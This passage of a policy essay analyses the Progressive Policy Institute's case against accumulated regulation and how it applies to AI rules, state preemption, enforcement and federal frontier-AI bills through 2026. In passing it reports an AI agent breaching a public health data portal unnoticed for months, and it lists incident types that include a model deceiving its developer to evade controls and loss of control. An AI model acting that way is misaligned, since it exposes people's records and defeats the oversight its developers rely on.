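Mandel thought self-interest was the easiest of these problems to fix, since the White House could watch agencies more closely. Only the last point depends on accumulation. He cited research by Joseph Aldy, who found that only two of the 24 major rules that executive agencies issued in 2014 came from such reviews.

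The Obama administration replied that its review had already produced more than $10 billion in savings over five years. Mandel and Carew answered that many of the changes were still proposals and that just two of them accounted for $7.5 billion. Aldy's suggestion was more modest than a new institution. He said an agency could pick two or three of its largest rules and study their effects in depth.

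PPI proposed a Regulatory Improvement Commission. Mandel took the idea from the commissions that chose which military bases to close after Congress had been unable to agree. The president and congressional leaders of both parties would appoint eight members, and the public would have 60 days to nominate rules. Within 12 to 18 months, the commission would send Congress a package of 15 to 20 changes. Congress would vote once on the whole package, without amendments, the president would sign it, and the commission would dissolve.

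The single vote stops legislators from protecting their favourite rules one by one, but it also means they must accept a change they think harmful to get the others. Mandel expected sceptics to see the commission as a "Trojan horse" for dismantling whole areas of regulation that industry dislikes, and he offered to keep controversial subjects such as the Clean Air Act out of the early rounds. Congress would also have to approve both the commission and its package, which is a real safeguard. Mandel and Carew's essay in The Regulatory Review, *A Politically and Technically Feasible Approach for Handling Regulatory Accumulation*, contrasts this requirement with the rival SCRUB Act, under which a commission's changes would have taken effect unless Congress voted to stop them.

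The proposal suits one of PPI's mechanisms, conflict between particular rules, much better than the others. If such conflicts are the problem, fixing 15 or 20 could help a good deal. If the problem is the accumulation of thousands of individually harmless rules, removing 20 will make little difference. Mandel described the commission as a small step to build trust, and it would need a great many rounds to reduce that accumulation. It also could not resolve some conflicts, because it had no power over state, tribal, county or city rules, which include the 275 or more green building codes that Mandel and Carew complain of.

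The idea drew support from both parties. Senators Angus King, an independent, and Roy Blunt, a Republican, introduced a bill in 2013. Patrick Murphy, a Democrat, and Mick Mulvaney, a Republican, followed with a House bill in 2014 that had 20 co-sponsors. Neither became law before that Congress ended. In February 2015, Mandel asked senators to consider the bill once it was reintroduced.

### Europe as the test

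The European Union is the obvious place to look for the cost of digital rules because it has so many. Its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018, and the EU has since added laws on large platforms, online content, data sharing and AI. In a 2026 interview reported in PYMNTS's *AI Policy Shifts From Innovation to Economic Payoff*, Mandel said there was "no sign in the data" that these layers of rules had sped up European productivity growth.

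The lack of faster growth is a fair answer to officials who promised that the rules would raise productivity, but it is not evidence that the rules slowed growth. Researchers have looked for direct evidence of the GDPR's costs.

Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, reviews several of these studies in *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025). Aridor and colleagues found that when the law required people to opt in to tracking, a large online travel intermediary lost data on 12.5 percent of its consumers, along with some advertising revenue, although the data from those who consented was more valuable. Peukert and colleagues found that the market for web technology services became more concentrated after the law. Bruegel attributes this to the high fixed costs of compliance, which large firms can spread over more sales. One estimate puts the annual cost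 of compliance at up to €500,000 for small and medium-sized firms and €10 million for large organisations.

These costs are real, and the concentration will disappoint anyone who hoped the GDPR would restrain big technology firms. But Bruegel points out that some of the cost is deliberate. The law requires firms to collect no more data than they need, which makes data more expensive in Europe. Whether that is a waste depends on how much Europeans value their privacy, which productivity figures don't measure.

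The studies also measure the cost of one law, C(A), rather than how the GDPR interacts with later laws. Bruegel's evidence on that interaction is mixed. The GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act have overlapping reporting duties, the kind of duplication PPI worries about. But an additional European law can also lower the interaction cost if it replaces different national approaches with one set of rules for firms selling across the continent. This saving has been smaller than it should be because national authorities enforce the GDPR unevenly, and Bruegel thinks this inconsistency is probably the main reason for Europe's disadvantage.

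Bruegel's researchers do share one of Mandel's suspicions. They reviewed the European Commission's impact assessments for 14 significant digital proposals since 2019 and found that none mentioned a possible negative effect on growth.

The strongest argument that European rules do not hold back innovation comes from Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper. Using 4.7 million patent applications, they found no absolute fall in European patenting after the GDPR, the Green Deal or the AI Act. For privacy technology, the comparison with the United States is mixed. European applications rose by 23 percent after the GDPR, while American ones rose by 47 percent. But among patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, which they used as a proxy for quality, the increase was 71 percent in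 Europe and 44 percent in the United States. They also compared Europe with a weighted mix of the United States and Japan, used to estimate what would have happened without the GDPR, and found a negative effect that was not statistically significant.

Tomić and Dragičević also estimate that regulation explains only about 2 percent of the gap between European and American research spending as a share of GDP, far less than industry mix or fragmented capital markets. This estimate is weak evidence about the effects of accumulated rules, because it relies on the same kind of OECD index that fell in Canada while the number of rules rose. Their index measures barriers to competition, not privacy law or the number of overlapping rules.

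The patent counts have a similar weakness. For the GDPR, they cover computer security and cryptography, where a privacy law encourages invention. Patents in those fields could rise even if the law kept firms from developing other products that rely on personal data. For the AI Act, the comparison includes only one year after the Commission proposed the law in 2021 and none after the EU adopted it in 2024. The paper makes a collapse in European innovation seem very unlikely. The laws may still have slowed innovation moderately, but neither Mandel nor his critics have measured how much of any slowdown would come from the layering of laws.

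### Regulatory debt

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, published in Tech Policy Press in December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) offer a different explanation of why rules accumulate. They adapt the programmers' term "technical debt", which refers to shortcuts that make software harder to change later. In their account, regulatory debt builds up when a government fails to pass laws suited to a new technology and stretches laws written for other purposes to cover it. In one of their examples, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations.

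Mandel used almost the same metaphor in 2015, when he told the Senate committee that enough "minor" requests for new features turn a simple program into a bloated one full of bugs. He saw the number of additions as the problem, whereas Ramzanali and Lenhart blame the missing foundation, which they want Congress to rebuild with new laws and an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

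The mobile health example fits Kalmenovitz and colleagues' diagnosis at least as well as PPI's. The developer of a diabetes app had to deal with agencies and rules that predated smartphones. A law written for such apps might have saved developers more than repealing any one of the old rules, but only if it replaced some of them. If Congress creates a new technology agency and leaves the existing ones with all their powers, companies will have one more regulator that can contradict the others, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues' results suggest that this will raise companies' costs.

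## How PPI applies the argument to AI rules

### A three-year pause

In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Fung responded in June with PPI's alternative, a three-year moratorium that Congress would pass as an ordinary law while it wrote a national framework. PPI objected both to the ban's length and to Republicans' use of reconciliation, which lets budget measures through the Senate on a simple majority, for something that had little to do with the budget.

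Fung's objection to a ten-year limit is itself precautionary. Fung argues AI changes so quickly that the most important problems may be ones lawmakers haven't heard of yet. A three-year limit reduces the risk of leaving such problems without a remedy, and Fung expects the deadline to give Congress a strong incentive to act.

Fung sums up the framework's rules on transparency, competition and abuse in one sentence, without saying what firms would have to disclose or who would enforce the rules. The description therefore fits either a mild law or a strict one. "Transparency", for example, could mean publishing a short summary of how a model works or undergoing outside audits.

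### The privacy precedent

Most of Fung's case rests on what happened to privacy law. California passed a comprehensive privacy act in 2018, and five states had one by June 2022, when Congress was considering the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. That bill would have barred states from exceeding its protections. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, and Gavin Newsom, California's governor, objected that it would weaken Californians' protections, and it never reached a House vote. By 2024, when Congress tried again, 18 states had their own laws, and the new bill never left committee. Fung blames the spread of state laws for both failures and concludes that Congress should set rules for AI before the states do.

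The state laws probably explain part of the failure, but Congress hadn't passed a national privacy law before 2018 either, and no state had a comprehensive one to defend then. Fung also mentions the conflict between the parties over preemption (federal law overriding state law) as an obstacle. A moratorium would not resolve that conflict. If Congress had frozen state privacy law in 2018 and then failed to legislate, people in the 20 states that now have comprehensive privacy laws would have gone without them for as long as the freeze lasted.

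Fung makes a separate argument about the cost to firms. State privacy laws differ on consent for sensitive data, on tools that let people opt out everywhere at once, and on whether individuals can sue. Fung says a business therefore can't just follow the strictest state's law everywhere. That is true where the laws demand different procedures, but a firm that asks everyone for opt-in consent will usually satisfy a state that requires only an opt-out.

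The paper's cost figure comes from a 2022 study by Daniel Castro and two colleagues at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. They estimated that if all 50 states passed comprehensive privacy laws, compliance would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, with small businesses bearing about a fifth of it. That is roughly $100 billion a year, but only 20 states had such laws when Fung wrote. If costs rose in proportion to the number of states, the figure for 20 would be $40 billion a year. Costs surely don't rise that evenly, since California would add more to the total than Wyoming, and overlapping laws can cost more or less together than separately.

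A national privacy law would also cost firms money, so preemption would save them the cost of the state laws minus the cost of the federal one. Fung gives only the first number. If a federal law cost $60 billion a year, replacing 50 state laws with it would save $40 billion, not $100 billion. The estimate also doesn't apply to AI, because nearly every business holds personal data, while a law on the most advanced models applies to a handful of developers.

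### How far the states disagree

Fung wrote that no state had yet passed comprehensive AI regulation, which put Congress "ahead of the curve". Four months later, another PPI paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (Goldberg and Hansen, 2025), said that Colorado had enacted a broad AI law in 2024. Fung could answer that "broad" is less than "comprehensive", since Colorado's law dealt with "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or health care. Even if Colorado counts, five states had privacy laws in 2022, so the point about timing still holds. The mistake, if it is one, matters more for the claim that firms faced a serious conflict of laws. With only one broad state law, that claim has to rest on the narrower laws that 26 states had passed on subjects from elections to employment.

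Since then, some important state laws have turned out fairly similar. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* finds "common requirements" in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all cover the most advanced models. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", in which states develop the rules and Congress adopts them. Knapp (2026) also argues, in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, that the worry about a patchwork doesn't match what states have done.

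PPI's best reply is that these three laws are a small part of state AI legislation. States have also legislated on deepfakes, watermarks and medical uses of AI, where they may agree much less, and they can enforce even identical laws differently, as EU countries have with the GDPR. But all three frontier laws came after Fung's paper. A moratorium that began in the summer of 2025 would have stopped them, and Congress would have had no state models to copy. It would also have denied state legislators the freedom to experiment that Fung wants for developers. A defender could say that a failed product mainly hurts the firm that made it, whereas a bad state law burdens firms elsewhere, but a product such as a faulty medical system can also harm people who had no part in the experiment.

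Another risk is that Congress does nothing. Fortune (2026) reported in June that federal legislation had stalled while states were scrutinising how chatbots interact with children. If Congress had adopted Fung's moratorium in the summer of 2025, nearly half of its term would have elapsed by December 2026 without a federal law to replace the state rules.

The best answer to this is Goldberg and Hansen's point that existing law still applies. Fraud, deception and discrimination are illegal whether or not someone uses AI to commit them, and the attorneys general of Massachusetts and Oregon have said so in guidance. In California, a plaintiff has brought a discrimination claim against the software company Workday over decisions made with AI. But laws like these mostly apply after the harm has occurred. They don't generally require a developer to test hiring software before selling it, and a rejected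 applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Ramzanali and Lenhart blame Congress's earlier failure to regulate search engines, app stores and cloud services for "vast technical and business opacity", and such opacity makes it hard to sue.

### Advice to the states

PPI followed the moratorium proposal with two papers on state policy in October 2025. Mandel (2025), in *An AI Innovation Toolbox for Governors*, compared AI with the car industry of the 1980s and 1990s, when governors competed for assembly plants. He recommended:

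- tax incentives for AI start-ups and data centres
- faster approval of grid investment, and long-term commitments on power supply
- partnerships with universities
- subsidised training for workers
- AI "extension programs", modelled on the services that advise farmers and small manufacturers.

The extension programmes fit Mandel's diagnosis of the physical industries best, because a small builder probably has no one on staff who can choose an AI system.

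Tax incentives are harder to justify nationally. If two states bid for a data centre that a company would have built in one of them anyway, the company gets a tax break without building an extra data centre. Mandel says the literature finds that the benefits of such policies substantially exceed the costs on average, but he is referring to a package that combined tax breaks with training and extension services. A finished data centre also employs far fewer people than a car plant.

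*PPI Unveils AI Innovation Toolbox to Help Governors Compete* warned that states focused "solely" on AI risk were missing out on growth. A state can use the toolbox and still regulate AI.

Goldberg and Hansen's paper is about who should enforce the AI laws that states pass. Goldberg is a managing partner at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies. Goldberg and Hansen accept that people injured by AI should be able to sue for compensation, but they oppose a private right of action that would let uninjured people sue for penalties fixed by statute.

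PPI's main example is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which set a penalty of $1,000 per violation for firms that collected data such as fingerprints without proper disclosure. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that plaintiffs did not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. The restaurant chain White Castle, whose 9,500 Illinois employees scanned their fingerprints at work, faced potential liability of $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per employee.

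Less persuasively, Goldberg and Hansen use a study from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, to contrast an average payout of $506 to plaintiffs with $11.5 million for the lawyers. This compares one person's payment with the fee for representing a whole class. If 50,000 people each received $506, they would get about $25 million in total.

Goldberg and Hansen would leave enforcement to state attorneys general, who can investigate before they sue and give firms a chance to fix mistakes. California's attorney general reported that 75 percent of the notices his office sent under the state's privacy act had led the company to comply. But Goldberg and Hansen would allow financial penalties for AI use only if someone used the AI "maliciously" and it caused "specific, identifiable harm". They would also give companies that complied with the rules a complete safe harbour, whereas Colorado's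 law gave them only a presumption that the state could rebut.

The malice requirement is the weakest part of the proposal. Suppose a company carelessly sells hiring software that rejects disabled applicants. It didn't act maliciously, so the state couldn't fine it, and the applicants could get compensation only if they found out. Goldberg and Hansen praise prosecutors' judgement about when a fine is appropriate, but their proposal gives prosecutors little room to use it.

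The two papers' proposals also work against each other. Light-touch regulation is easiest to defend when the law can punish harm after it occurs, because firms then have a reason to be careful even without specific rules. Fung would hold back the early rules, while Goldberg and Hansen would weaken the later penalties. That would leave compensation for people who can prove an injury, orders to fix faults, and whatever Congress passes, which may be enough for an obvious fraud with a known victim. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that enforcement rules, including those for class actions, will strongly affect whether AI policies succeed. PPI could keep its proposed ban on no-injury suits and still leave adequate remedies if it supported letting states fine careless firms.

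### Harm that comes to light late

A policy of trying first and correcting later works only if somebody notices the harm and it can be undone or compensated for. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

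The small direct effects support PPI's case, since most failures of a new technology are survivable. But the Australian government didn't know about the problem for about three months, so it couldn't correct it. In a worse breach, patients' records could easily spread in that time, and no court could make them private again. Goldberg and Hansen's test would also do little here if it applied in Australia, because there would be no penalty unless someone had used the agent maliciously and an identifiable person had suffered. Companies would therefore have less reason to prevent the next breach.

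A duty to report incidents would deal with much of this without requiring anyone's permission to experiment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, lists three kinds of "critical safety incident" that count even if nobody is hurt:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work
- a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls
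- loss of control of a model.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*, the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to report security breaches, safety incidents and dangerous capabilities. PPI could support either reporting duty as a transparency measure.

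Reporting does little good if the first failure is a catastrophe. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo from Third Way, another centrist think tank, argues for mandatory government vetting of frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. Sexton grants that catastrophes such as an AI-assisted bioweapon are still theoretical, but says the capabilities are already real, especially in cyberattacks.

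Whether vetting is worth its cost depends largely on how much it reduces the chance of a disaster, which nobody knows. If delaying a model costs the public $5 billion in lost benefits, and vetting reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, the expected saving is $10 billion and the delay is worthwhile. If vetting reduces the chance by only a tenth of a point, the expected saving is $1 billion, less than the cost of the delay. PPI's argument about lost experiments is strongest against rules that cover every product and much weaker against vetting a few frontier models, since most experiments could continue during the vetting.

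PPI has barely addressed this risk. Fung mentions "high-risk use cases" among the questions for future policy but doesn't discuss catastrophic ones. Mandel (2026) comes closest in *The Next Phase of the AI Revolution*, where he notes a worry that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will expose Americans to dangerous cyberattacks as they catch up with the best closed models. He then turns to how businesses can keep control of their own data, and says he is not calling for "heavy-handed regulation". Problems with open-weight models are particularly hard to correct later, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

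### From the moratorium to the December bills

The Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to strip the moratorium from the budget bill. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the measure, blames the defeat on vague drafting and the effort to fit the measure into the reconciliation rules. Fung had also objected to using reconciliation, so the vote doesn't clearly show whether senators would reject a three-year pause proposed through the ordinary legislative process. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* says the provision would have removed nearly all targeted state AI regulation and "replaced it with nothing". It predicts that any new moratorium would need to come with substantive federal rules.

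President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In November 2025 he demanded "one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On December 11 he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to review those laws, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*. The order did not itself preempt any state laws (VanDruff and Gorecki 2025, *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*). The White House released a draft national framework in March 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026).

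The task force's first success was against Colorado's law. The legislature had already postponed the law to June 30, 2026, according to the Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI*. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case against the law, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days after that, a federal court blocked enforcement entirely, Jung writes. By June a narrower replacement was awaiting the governor's signature. The original law therefore provided no evidence of what its duties would have cost firms or what harm they would have prevented.

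In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment, which Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*. The draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to a CQ-Roll Call report carried by ArcaMax. It would also require audits and fine developers that did not comply up to $1 million a day. The pause is similar in length to the one in Fung's plan, but the draft would set federal rules at the same time instead of leaving Congress to write them later.

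Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Obernolte-Trahan bill the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative" because it would override so many state laws. Public Citizen objected in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* that the bill would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to act. NetChoice, a technology industry group, supported the effort but thought the audits too aggressive.

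In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), Daniel Castro, who co-wrote the $1 trillion estimate, describes a choice between two alliances. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans want to constrain the technology companies, while pragmatists in both parties want faster adoption. PPI belongs with the pragmatists.

Three major proposals on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

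- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended harm to third parties.

PPI appears to have published no position on the December 2025 order, the June 2026 draft, or the three December proposals. Fung's argument would count against the three proposals in one respect, because each would set a federal minimum without overriding stronger state laws. Companies could still face duties that differ from state to state on top of the federal ones.
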